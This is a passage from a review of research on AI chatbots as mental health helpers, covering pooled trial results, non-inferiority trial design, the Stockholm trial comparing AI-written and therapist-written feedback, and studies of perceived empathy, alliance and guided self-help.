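### Smaller effects in the pooled trials

Early estimates of chatbots' effects were high. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents* pooled 15 trials published before late May 2023 and found an effect size of 0.64 for depression and larger effects for generative systems.

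Later reviews have mostly been less favourable. The 2025 meta-analysis from the first section, *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, separated scripted chatbots from LLMs. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) pooled trials of chatbots that were at least partly generative. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* then published a review of 20 trials of generative AI in November 2026, and Yesil (2026) summarises its results in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* covers only chatbots that deliver CBT.

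In this table, positive numbers favour the chatbot.

| Review | Type of chatbot | Depression (95% confidence interval) | Anxiety (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* | Scripted | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Same review | LLM | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Generative or partly generative | 0.30 (0.004 to 0.59) for all symptoms together | – |
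| Review summarised by Yesil | Generative | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | CBT chatbots | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |

The reviews cover different systems and different people, and the first trials of a new treatment often show better results than later ones, so the drop from 0.64 to between 0.2 and 0.4 doesn't mean that chatbots have got worse. But the early figure is a poor guide to how much a chatbot will help a depressed person today.

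In the first two rows, the estimated effect is larger for LLMs (0.41) than for scripted chatbots (0.27), but the LLM estimate is too imprecise to show that LLMs work better. Its confidence interval runs from serious harm to a benefit greater than that of any established therapy, mainly because so few trials had tested LLMs. Only the scripted chatbots had a statistically significant effect on depression, and that effect was small.

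Results also vary between trials of generative chatbots. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% prediction interval of −0.85 to 1.67. This is the range in which the true effect of another chatbot, in another setting, would probably lie, whereas a confidence interval shows only how uncertain the average is. Someone choosing a new generative chatbot therefore can't assume it will have the average effect, or any benefit. Chatbots that mainly offered company and conversation did better in this analysis than those that helped with particular tasks. One would expect the opposite from human therapy, where purely supportive treatment tends to do worse, but 14 trials are too few to settle the question.

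The trials are of poor quality. Of the 20 in the November 2026 review, 14 had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. The average effect on depression was barely significant, and it lost significance when the reviewers calculated the confidence interval with a stricter method (−0.04 to 0.46). Few of the trials followed people for more than three months.

Some of this evidence may be out of date. Zhang's team finished its search in March 2025, so every trial it pooled used a model that is now old. Newer models might help people more, or they might write better replies without helping more.

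Chatbots tend to show smaller effects against stronger comparison groups. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with university students, analysed weak and strong controls separately. Against no treatment or a low-intensity control, chatbots had an effect size of 0.41 for depression and 0.44 for anxiety. Two other comparisons tested a chatbot called MYLO against a control that also offered conversation. MYLO had no reliable advantage, and for depression the estimate slightly favoured the control (−0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.91 to 0.58). That interval is too wide to show that the two were equal, but it leaves open the possibility that much of a chatbot's effect comes from having something to talk to, whatever its method.

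Reviewers sometimes draw the line between weak and strong controls in different places. Zhang and colleagues counted routine care, self-help reading and continued school support all as "active" controls. Psychotherapy researchers normally put usual care in a separate category, because it can mean anything from a course of medication to a leaflet. A chatbot that beats an "active" control in one review may therefore not have beaten anything a therapist would call treatment.

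These averages look low compared with therapy's average effect of 0.77 in the published depression trials, and even with the 0.43 that remains after adjusting for missing studies. Part of the gap probably comes from the participants. The 2025 review of scripted and LLM chatbots accepted trials with healthy people, who have few symptoms to reduce, whereas the therapy trials recruited people with diagnosed disorders. The two sets of trials also used different mixes of control conditions. The pooled trials therefore don't establish how far chatbots fall short of therapists, but they don't support the claim that chatbots are now as effective.

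*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a full year, much longer than most chatbot trials. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports that about one in eight women has depressive symptoms in the perinatal period. Offering a chatbot to mothers in general would therefore reach many who have little to gain, and some people who get access to an app never use it. But a health service would probably offer a chatbot in the same way.

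### How a non-inferiority trial works

To find out whether an AI helper can match therapists, researchers need a trial that compares the two. They also need a statistical test designed to show that the AI helper is about as good, because a small trial may find no significant difference even when therapists do better.

In a non-inferiority trial, such as the SUMMIT trial of nurses and midwives, researchers instead start by assuming that the new treatment is unacceptably worse and have to show that it isn't. They set a margin, which is the largest loss they are willing to accept, and at the end they calculate a 95% confidence interval for how much worse the new treatment is. The new treatment is non-inferior if the whole interval lies below the margin, and unacceptably worse if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval includes the margin, the trial is inconclusive.

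Whether a trial can show non-inferiority depends heavily on its size. SUMMIT's interval extended to 0.86, just inside the margin of 0.89. With half as many women and the same average difference, it would have extended to about 1.07, and the trial would have been inconclusive. A new treatment can also be non-inferior and still significantly worse than the old one, as when the margin is 0.30 and the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.25.

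The non-inferiority margin should depend on how much good the established treatment does. Suppose therapy's advantage over no therapy is 0.43, the cautious estimate for depression, and the margin is 0.30. An AI helper that was worse than therapy by just under 0.30 would provide less than a third of therapy's benefit, but it would still count as non-inferior in a big enough trial.

The comparison treatment also has to work in the trial itself. If the therapists achieve nothing, because the patients were barely ill or seldom turned up, a useless app will match them. Statisticians call a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one "assay sensitivity". Sloppy work in an ordinary trial usually hurts the new treatment by hiding a real benefit, but in a non-inferiority trial it can help the new treatment by making everyone's results look alike. The best safeguard is a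 third group that gets no treatment, so researchers can check that the therapists' patients did better than that group.

Standards can also slip from one trial to the next, a problem known as "biocreep". If an AI helper is truly 0.1 standard deviations worse than therapists, it would pass a trial with a margin of 0.30 and about 400 people per group four times out of five. A clinic might then adopt it, and the developer might test the next version against it instead of therapists. If the second version is another 0.1 worse, it will probably pass too. After four such rounds, the clinic's patients would be 0.4 worse off than they were with therapists, even though every version passed its trial. That loss is nearly as large as the cautious estimate of therapy's benefit.

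AI developers are especially exposed to this because they replace their models so often, and the previous version is the cheapest comparison. New versions may be better than old ones, but a developer who wants to claim equivalence with therapists needs to keep comparing its models with therapists, or at least include an untreated group from time to time.

### AI and human feedback in Stockholm

The Stockholm trial (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*) included both therapists and an untreated group. It randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups of 43 to 45 people. Five groups followed the same nine-week online CBT programme, which came from a Swedish self-help manual and included graded exposure. The sixth was on a waiting list.

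Four of the five treatment groups also got written feedback on their homework about once a week. A therapist wrote the feedback for half of these participants, and an AI wrote it for the other half. In each half, the researchers told one group that the feedback came from a therapist and the other that it came from an AI, so one group in each half was deceived. The fifth group did the programme without feedback, as unguided self-help.

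This design separates the effect of the AI's messages from the effect of patients' expectations. In an ordinary comparison, patients who know they are talking to an AI may do worse because its messages are worse or because they gave up on it in advance. Participants had consented to possible deception, and when the researchers offered to tell them the truth at the end, only about 20% wanted to know.

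The human baseline was 13 therapists, of whom three were licensed psychologists and ten were psychology students in their last term of clinical training. The AI feedback came from OpenAI models, mostly GPT-5.1. A licensed psychologist read every message before it went out and changed none of them.

The main outcome was a social anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, and participants started at about 40 on average. In the table, a positive difference means the first group ended up more anxious than the second.

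| Comparison | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against human feedback | 1.15 (−3.62 to 5.91) | 0.10 |
| Told "AI" against told "human" | −0.73 (−5.52 to 4.06) | −0.07 |
| Any feedback against unguided self-help | 0.96 (−4.69 to 6.60) | 0.09 |
| Any treatment against waiting list | −13.64 (−17.96 to −9.31) | −1.23 |

The margin for AI feedback was 3.32 points, or 0.30 standard deviations. The confidence interval extends to 5.91, so the trial did not show that AI feedback was non-inferior. It did not show that AI feedback was worse either, since the interval also includes zero and a moderate advantage for the AI. Hlynsson and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which gave a 79% chance that the difference was smaller than the margin in either direction, a 17% chance that AI feedback was worse by more than the margin, and a 4% chance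 that it was better by more than the margin. AI feedback was probably close to human feedback, but a 17% chance that it was meaningfully worse is too high to claim equivalence.

The trial never had a good chance of establishing non-inferiority, even if the two kinds of feedback were equally good. The researchers had planned for 480 participants but stopped at 263, and they put that chance (the statistical power) at 50% to 60%. But only 48 of the 88 people in each feedback condition filled in the final questionnaire, and with the standard error the researchers report (2.41 points), the power was only about 28%. At the same dropout rate, a new trial would need about four times as many participants to reach 80%.

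Missing scores also make the 1.15-point difference less certain than it looks. Among people who completed the final questionnaire, those with AI feedback averaged 28.2 and those with human feedback 24.2, a gap of 4.0 points. Adjusting for starting scores reduced the gap to 3.12 points, with an interval from −1.24 to 7.48. The main analysis gives a smaller difference because it also uses the weekly scores of people who later left. That is usually the better approach, since people who stay to the end are not typical, but it assumes that the earlier scores and other recorded information account for who went missing. A sceptic could reasonably think the true gap is closer to 3 points than to 1.

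The AI and human feedback groups also looked similar on other measures. Their depression and general anxiety scores at the end differed by less than half a point. People with AI feedback reported an average of 4.4 negative effects of treatment and people with human feedback reported 3.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most common negative effect was feeling more anxious, which is normal when a treatment asks people to do what they fear.

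### Expecting less from an AI

Before randomisation, 349 applicants rated how credible the treatment seemed, once imagining feedback from a therapist and once from an AI. Therapist feedback averaged 35.0 points and AI feedback 30.0. Of the applicants, 74% found therapist feedback more credible and 14% found AI feedback more credible.

This scepticism had no visible effect on how much people improved. Participants who believed, or at least had heard, that an AI was writing to them improved about as much as the others. The alliance was also about the same regardless of who wrote the feedback or what participants had heard about it. In Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), Per Carlbring, the professor who led the study, says that participants replied to AI feedback by saying that nobody had ever understood them so well and that their therapist had chosen the right profession.

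The deception only partly worked, which weakens the finding about belief. At the end, participants rated how likely they thought it was that a human had written to them, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

| Actual source | Told "human" | Told "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 58 | 30 |
| AI | 35 | 22 |

People who had received AI feedback under a human's name leaned towards thinking it came from an AI. Even those correctly told they had a human therapist were unsure. The trial therefore compared different degrees of suspicion, and it can't show how patients who are certain they have a human would differ from those certain they have an AI. Patients' beliefs about their treatment can matter a great deal in social anxiety. Hlynsson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which patients with the disorder took the antidepressant escitalopram. When the researchers described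 it as an active placebo, the response rate was less than a third of what it was when patients knew what they were taking.

Participants who reported a stronger alliance tended to have slightly less anxiety in the next phase of treatment, while less anxiety did not predict a stronger alliance later. One would expect this pattern if the alliance helps people recover. But the association was small, came from the 86 people with complete data, and would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The alliance scores also come from people who exchanged one message a week with somebody they never met, so they are weak evidence about the bond that might form in live conversation.

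### When the human baseline adds nothing measurable

The comparison with unguided self-help is the most awkward result for anyone who wants to use these therapists as a baseline. People who worked through the programme alone averaged 24.4 at the end, and people who received feedback averaged 26.2. The adjusted difference was about one point in favour of no feedback, which chance could easily explain.

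The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), shows that the team expected feedback to help, with an effect size of 0.46 for guided over unguided treatment. That is about 5.1 points on the questionnaire, slightly more than the largest benefit inside the confidence interval (4.69).

If human feedback added nothing in this trial, an AI whose messages had no effect might have matched it. Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is called assay sensitivity. The large effect against the waiting list doesn't solve it, because that effect came from the whole package, including the nine modules that the self-help group also got. It would be misleading to credit the AI or the therapists with an effect size of 1.23.

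The margin looks too generous for the same reason. At 0.30, it is about two thirds of the benefit the team expected from human feedback, so AI feedback could have provided less than half of that benefit and still passed in a large enough trial.

Human support in online therapy may still be useful despite this result. Only 20 of the 44 people in the self-help group completed the final questionnaire, and those who persist without any support may be unusually motivated. Hlynsson and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which human guidance led to slightly better results and less dropout than technological guidance. The fairest reading is that feedback generally has a modest benefit, which this trial could not detect.

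A trial that compares AI support with human support therefore also needs a group that gets neither. Suppose a clinic already offers this programme and its therapists spend about 20 minutes a week on each patient. An AI that drafts the feedback could save much of that time, but so could dropping the feedback. The clinic would need to know what patients lose in each case. The realistic alternative to AI feedback may be the programme on its own, which did surprisingly well.

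The trial's therapists wrote short weekly messages, and most of them were still students, so it provides no evidence about an hour of face-to-face therapy. The analysis did not allow for differences between the 13 therapists, which probably makes the published interval a little too narrow. The AI also worked under supervision. The psychologist altered nothing, which is reassuring about the messages in this trial, but a rare dangerous message might not appear among so few patients. Carlbring himself says the study has not shown that AI can replace psychologists.

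The researchers registered the trial publicly in April 2026, after most of the recruitment was over, so readers can't use the registry to confirm that they chose the margin before seeing any data. Carlbring has also received fees from OpenAI, whose models wrote the feedback. Neither fact is a reason to dismiss the results, especially since the researchers report plainly that the main test failed.

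### Other trials with human therapists

The other prominent experiment with a human arm is the Limbic trial, in which clinicians scored the AI's CBT sessions above those of licensed therapists. Its participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026), but each had only one session by text. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2026) describes the result as superior delivery of CBT. This claim concerns the quality of the sessions, and one session is too little treatment to show whether people recover. The Stockholm group has also run a trial of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety, but it compared them with each other.

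Some older chatbot trials compared the chatbot with human care. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* puts them in a separate category for psychological help from counsellors, doctors and nurses. A result from that category could mean that a chatbot matched a course of therapy or a few conversations with a nurse, so it is useful only to a reader who checks what care the control group received in each trial.

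Carlbring's team is planning a larger trial to test whether AI feedback is equivalent to feedback from therapists. The trial will also need a large unguided group. If feedback improves outcomes by only 0.2 standard deviations, it would take about 400 people with feedback and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, even if nobody dropped out.

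## Can an AI supply the relationship?

Participants in the Stockholm trial reported about the same alliance whether a therapist or an AI wrote to them, so an AI can apparently supply something that people rate as a relationship. But a relationship with a helper has several parts, and an AI might supply only some of them. Someone who sees a good therapist every week may feel understood, agree with the therapist on what to work on, and grow attached. They may also believe that the therapist cares about them, and do their homework because the therapist will ask about it at the next session.

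### How empathic the replies sound

Most of the evidence concerns perceived empathy. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots' written replies to patients with those of doctors, nurses and other professionals. Raters found the chatbot more empathic in 13 of the 15. The 13 studies with usable data all tested ChatGPT, and their average effect size was 0.87. This means a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply had about a 73% chance of seeming more empathic than a randomly chosen professional's.

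None of the raters had asked the questions themselves, so they could judge whether a reply sounded kind but not whether it made the person who asked feel understood. They were clinicians, students, laypeople and patients acting as proxies for those who had asked, and nearly all of them rated the replies without knowing who had written them. Most gave a single score, often from 1 to 5, for how empathic the text seemed. The only study that used a validated empathy questionnaire found an effect size of just 0.15.

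The human baseline was also weak for our purposes. Four of the studies took their questions from Reddit, where doctors answer strangers for free. In one of them, raters judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. A doctor who types two sentences between appointments is probably just trying to answer the question, while ChatGPT can produce a long reply without that time pressure. Length seems to matter, because in one study ChatGPT's advantage was no longer statistically significant when its replies were brief. Professionals replied to their own patients in only two studies. ChatGPT was ahead in one (0.48) and well behind in the other (−0.99).

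The review has no data on how tired or rushed the professionals were, so fatigue is only a plausible explanation for their low scores. A hurried reply is a fair baseline for a clinic that wants help with patients' emails, because that is typical practice, but it is a poor stand-in for the work of a therapist who has an hour and can see the patient's face. Only one of the 15 studies compared the chatbot with licensed mental health professionals, and they too were answering questions from social media.

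Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, used a stronger baseline: psychologists, psychotherapists and psychiatrists who answer readers' letters in a Swedish newspaper, at a median length of 834 words. Forty-three licensed clinicians compared their answers with GPT-4's without knowing which was which. GPT-4 scored 3.45 out of 5 for emotional empathy and the experts 3.05, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation, much smaller than the 0.87 in the review. The clinicians saw no significant difference in scientific quality. The test covered only six letters, and GPT-4 had 20 earlier columns to imitate, but it evidently did at least as well as experts who had time to write.

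Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) used both a strong and a weak human baseline in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*. Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change, for example to drink less. For the strong baseline, an addiction psychiatrist rewrote the therapist's lines in 96 practice conversations as well as she could. For the weak one, the team recorded 34 real sessions. AI models then wrote their own replies to everything the client had said, and the researchers ranked the models and humans on counselling skill, with a penalty for wordiness.

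The best models only sometimes beat the psychiatrist's polished lines, but in the real sessions Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first 26 times out of 34 and the psychiatrist 7 times. The psychiatrist's median turn there was 7 words long, compared with 27 to 46 for the models. Such short turns may be right for a live conversation because they leave the client room to talk. The clients' words were fixed in advance, so we don't know how they would have responded to the longer replies.

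A good reply is also only a small part of a session. According to *Therapy as an NLP Task*, LLMs might outperform counsellors at single empathic replies but are less able to lead a whole session.

### Can therapists tell which is which?

Professionals who read transcripts usually can't tell whether the helper was a person. In *Human-Human vs Human-AI Therapy*, Kuhail, Alturki and colleagues (2024) showed 63 therapists conversations between a client and either a therapist or Pi, a chatbot designed to be personable. The therapists guessed correctly 53.9% of the time, no better than chance, and rated Pi's conversations higher on average. The Swedish clinicians correctly identified the source of 45% of the newspaper answers.

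Two psychiatrists in the motivational interviewing study correctly judged whether a human or an AI had written the therapist's lines in 56% of transcripts, even though they knew that AI had written them in two thirds. A better measure is *d*-prime, which corrects for a tendency to guess one way and is zero for someone who can't tell the difference. Theirs was 0.17 for one model and 0.25 for the other. If half the transcripts had been human, those scores would have meant about 53% to 55% correct guesses.

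Laypeople do no better at telling AI replies from therapists' replies. In a study of replies to couples in therapy, 830 participants correctly identified 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT passes Turing test for psychotherapy, study says*.

One study points the other way. *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy* analysed 103 CBT sessions in which human or AI therapists treated clients played by an AI. Raters with experience of therapy could reliably identify the AI therapists and disliked them, while inexperienced raters could not identify them and preferred them to the human therapists. The AI therapists used more words, took fewer turns, and were more positive. Full sessions may give an experienced reader more clues than a short excerpt.

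These raters were all reading someone else's conversation. Their failure to spot the AI shows that its wording is convincing, but a client who knows they are talking to an AI may react differently to the same words.

### Alliance with a machine

Users rate their alliance with a chatbot on questionnaires, and the scores can be high. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* describes a therapeutic chatbot that users rated about as highly as people rate face-to-face therapists. *Waiting for a digital therapist* (Grodniewicz and Hohol, 2023), a philosophical analysis, reports that alliance with chatbots was weak in some studies and stronger than with human therapists in others.

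Agreement on goals and tasks is the easiest part of the alliance for an AI to supply. If someone wants to stop avoiding buses, an AI helper can confirm the goal, propose a first step and change that step when the person objects, all without having feelings.

The bond is harder to measure. Xu's *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* describes a common six-item questionnaire for apps, with two items each for goals, tasks and bond. One bond item reads "The app supports me to overcome challenges". A satisfied user of an app for runners could agree without feeling any attachment to it. Some questionnaires for human therapy ask instead whether patient and therapist respect each other, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a chatbot to respect someone. Grodniewicz and Hohol cite critics who say that simply replacing "therapist" with "app" in a questionnaire may keep items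 that don't apply to software and omit others that matter only for software.

People may also apply different standards to chatbots and therapists. Someone might give a chatbot 6 out of 7 because it was surprisingly warm for software, and give a therapist the same score because they would trust the therapist with their worst secret. Equal scores therefore don't show that the bonds are equal. It would be more useful to check whether the chatbot score predicts recovery, as the score does in human therapy. The Stockholm trial found a hint that it does, but in too few people to be sure.

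Xu's team followed 26 adults who used Woebot and Wysa for four weeks, using weekly surveys and interviews instead of the standard alliance questionnaires. Eighteen, including people with low and high well-being, described at least a slight bond with one or both chatbots. They tended to like the chatbot's advice and way of talking, and many valued a private conversation in which nobody judged them. The other eight felt no connection. This was a small group of volunteers, but it shows that some people feel attached even to a largely scripted program. Herbener, Klincewicz and Damholdt (2024) reviewed 17 studies in *A Narrative Review of the Active Ingredients in Psychotherapy* and concluded that it is an open question whether such attachment has the same effect as a bond with a therapist.

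### The same words under a different label

In the simplest experiments on disclosure, everyone gets AI-written messages, but the researchers tell some people that a human wrote them, so any difference in the ratings must come from the label.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described emotional experiences of their own and received replies. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and had more positive feelings afterwards, when they thought a human had written them. The difference was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling or care, as opposed to understanding. This makes sense, because an AI can evidently work out why someone is upset, but most people doubt that it shares the feeling.

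In Yin, Jia and Wakslak's *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), participants described a difficult situation and got a reply from either Bing Chat or another person, labeled truthfully or falsely as coming from an AI or a human. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but an AI label reduced the effect. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that when every reply was labeled truthfully, people felt equally heard by the AI and the human. The AI label roughly offset the advantage of the AI's better wording.

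Jain, Pareek and Carlbring (2024), in *Revealing the source*, found a different pattern. 140 young adults first rated advice from ChatGPT and from psychology students, believing that human counsellors had written all of it, and preferred ChatGPT's. Six months later, 111 of them rated the same advice with the true sources shown. ChatGPT's ratings barely changed, while the students' rose by 0.42 to 0.57 standard deviations, enough to put the students ahead on authenticity.

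Participants had thought all along that humans wrote the students' advice, so its label hadn't really changed. They seem to have valued the advice more once there was an AI to compare it with. But no group rated the advice twice without labels, so some of the change could have come from the passage of time.

*AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) reports a later experiment by Pareek and Jain in which 84 trainee clinical psychologists rated AI transcripts above human ones when they didn't know the source. The order reversed when the researchers swapped the labels.

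Other researchers have found only a small penalty. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, ran two experiments in which people rated advice for a friend whose relationship was in trouble. These are the average ratings of overall quality, out of 5, from the first experiment, which had 641 participants:

| Actual author | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
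|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| AI | 4.13 | 3.91 |

The AI label lowered the rating by about 0.10 standard deviations for human advice and 0.23 for AI advice. This effect did not meet the strict threshold for statistical significance that Festor and colleagues had set. When both were labelled truthfully, the AI's advice still scored higher than human advice (3.91 against 3.64). One likely reason for the small penalty is that the raters were reading advice meant for somebody else, and whether the author cares matters more to the person with the problem.

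Correlations between ratings and guesses about the author are less reliable. The Swedish clinicians gave an average of 4.12 for emotional empathy to answers they believed an expert had written and 2.42 to those they attributed to AI. But they hadn't been told who wrote the answers, so they may have attributed some to AI because they already found them cold.

People also tend to choose human empathy when they have the option. *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox* reports this from four studies with 691 people, even though they rated the AI's empathy higher. Festor and colleagues mention that Rubin's participants were willing to wait much longer for a human reply when they could have had one from an AI immediately. A higher rating for the AI's text therefore doesn't mean that someone who could have either would prefer the AI.

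These experiments all measured reactions to short messages. None shows that people recover more slowly when they know their helper is an AI, and in the Stockholm trial, participants' beliefs about the author had no visible effect on their improvement.

### Expecting to get better

In the contextual model, patients also benefit from expecting the treatment to work. This expectation is separate from the bond, since a patient can have confidence in a surgeon they dislike. Herbener and Damholdt (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy*, therefore describe two problems for AI helpers. People may doubt that an AI is a proper source of therapy, however well it performs (a "credibility gap"), and they may doubt that there is any feeling behind its kind words (a "genuineness gap").

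*Revealing the source* offers a little evidence that finding advice practical is different from finding it authentic. Participants who trusted robots and AI more rated ChatGPT's advice as somewhat more practical (a correlation of 0.25), but their trust was not significantly related to how authentic they found it.

The credibility gap should be easier to close. Therapists get some of their credibility from diplomas, professional titles and the standing of the clinics they work in. An AI helper could gain credibility from official approval and good trial results. Herbener and Damholdt suggest that this has already happened with online CBT, which patients now accept almost as readily as face-to-face treatment after years of official recognition. Some people may even find a machine more credible than a therapist, for example if they belong to a stigmatised group and expect it to be less prejudiced.

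If expectations affect outcomes, an AI helper's results could improve because more people come to believe in it, even if the AI itself doesn't change, and could get worse after a scandal. The results of a trial in 2026 would therefore depend on both the AI and its reputation at the time.

### Does it matter if nobody cares?

A more basic objection concerns the genuineness gap. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argue that AI can't replace human empathy in health care even in principle, because empathy involves feeling something and an AI feels nothing. On this view, improved models would only imitate empathy more convincingly.

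Grodniewicz and Hohol set out three possible replies:

- **Deflation.** Therapy may not need a relationship. Writing about one's troubles helps some people, for instance, though nobody answers. An AI might also make up for the missing relationship by delivering techniques more consistently than therapists do.
- **Mimicry.** What matters may be whether the patient feels that there is a relationship. Most chatbots already rely on this when they tell users that they will get through something together.
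- **Emulation.** Developers could break the relationship into components, such as trust and empathy, and build each of them into the AI.

Emulation is the most ambitious of these replies, but if developers reproduce only empathic behaviour, it is still mimicry and the original objection applies. Mimicry also works best when the user is most deceived, and Grodniewicz and Hohol suspect that it will fail people when they most need it. Someone whose depression hasn't lifted after two months, for example, may find that feeling cared for is no longer enough.

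Herbener and Damholdt explain more precisely how the lack of feeling could reduce the benefit. Suppose a man tells his therapist something he is ashamed of and expects disgust, but the therapist remains warm. Because he knows the therapist could have been disgusted, he takes the warmth as evidence that he is not disgusting and begins to think better of himself. If he tells a chatbot instead and believes it has no opinion of him, its warmth gives him no such evidence.

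This argument depends on what the patient believes about the AI, not on whether the AI has feelings. Whether or not an AI is conscious, it might help a patient who feels that it understands, but it would not help one who is sure that it is just a program. Experiments can therefore answer part of the question. So far the support for Herbener and Damholdt's account is indirect, as they acknowledge, and comes mostly from studies outside therapy.

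People vary a great deal in how readily they see a mind in a machine. According to Herbener and Damholdt, loneliness and social anxiety seem to make people more likely to do so. The contextual model implies that people with few good relationships would lose most from having an AI instead of a therapist, because they benefit most from a real relationship. But they may also be the people most likely to experience the AI as real company.

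The absence of a judging mind can also help. Several studies have found that people disclose more freely to artificial agents than to humans, perhaps because they have less to fear. The man with the shameful secret might never tell a therapist. However, other research that Herbener and Damholdt cite found that people prefer to confide in a human when they want emotional support. Talking may also help regardless of who is listening. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt better after disclosing their emotions for 25 minutes, whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI.

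Being cared about by someone may matter most when a person feels completely alone. Caring Contacts is a suicide prevention method in which staff send people short, supportive messages after a crisis. The messages contain almost no advice, so their value presumably lies largely in somebody having thought to send them. In *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts*, some of the young people interviewed saw advantages in using AI, such as faster replies. But one compared an undisclosed AI to a cardboard cutout put up in place of a person, and asked "how much more alone can you feel".

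### Answering to someone

A therapist also helps by expecting things of the patient. A patient who has promised to ride the bus before the next session will have to explain why if they don't. An AI helper can set the same task and send more reminders than any therapist would, but a user who hasn't done it can close the app, and few would be embarrassed. People find it easier to confess to an AI because it doesn't judge them, but that may also make the AI easier to ignore.

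Herbener and Damholdt expect low credibility to make people follow the treatment less faithfully, but they have no direct test of this. In the Stockholm trial, people with AI feedback were as likely to fill in the final questionnaire as people with human feedback. But half of them had been told that a therapist was writing to them, and filling in a questionnaire is much easier than facing a fear.

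One solution, proposed in *Therapy as an NLP Task*, is for LLMs to help with the techniques while human peers provide the relationship. A volunteer who phones once a week to ask how the bus ride went might supply most of the accountability at a fraction of the cost of therapy.

The person may need to do their part without visible help from AI, though. Rubin's participants found supposedly human replies less empathic when they suspected that AI had helped to write them. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated advice labelled "human" as more empathic than the same advice labelled "AI" (an effect size of 0.27), but they rated advice labelled "human + AI" no more empathic than advice labelled "AI". A therapist who saves time by letting an AI draft the weekly message may therefore lose much of the advantage of being human.

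## Can an AI supply the technique?

Therapists can write down much of what they teach. An online CBT course can explain why avoidance keeps a fear going and set exercises to reduce it, and many people improve with one without anyone's help. An AI helper therefore has to add something to the written course. Research on self-help gives a rough idea of how much there is to add.

### Self-help with and without a helper

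In guided self-help, people follow a structured treatment programme and get personal feedback from a helper. In unguided self-help, they follow it alone, although the software may send reminders. In *Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021) analysed individual records from 36 trials, covering 8,107 people with depressive symptoms. The courses averaged eight sessions over nine weeks.

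Only five trials compared guided and unguided courses directly, so the researchers used a network meta-analysis, which adds indirect evidence. For example, on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, guided courses beat a waiting list by 3.3 points at the end of treatment and unguided ones beat it by 2.5, so guidance should be worth about 0.8 points.

| Comparison | Advantage in points (95% confidence interval) |
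|---|---|
| Guided course over waiting list | 3.3 (2.6 to 3.9) |
| Unguided course over waiting list | 2.5 (1.8 to 3.2) |
| Guided course over usual care | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.3) |
| Unguided course over usual care | 0.9 (0.3 to 1.5) |
| Guided course over unguided course | 0.8 (0.2 to 1.4) |

The course alone provides about three quarters of the guided version's advantage over a waiting list and about half of its advantage over usual care. The response rate was 48% with guidance and 37% without, so about one more person responds for every nine who get a helper.

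People with worse depression gain more from guidance. Among those with moderately severe symptoms, 55% responded with a helper and 40% without one. For moderate symptoms, the rates were 46% and 39%. People with mild symptoms gained little or nothing on average, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit.

The advantage of guidance also seems to fade. Karyotaki and colleagues found no difference between guided and unguided courses six or twelve months after people entered the trials. By twelve months, guided courses were only 0.5 points ahead of usual care, a difference that was no longer statistically significant, so little benefit was left for guidance to account for.

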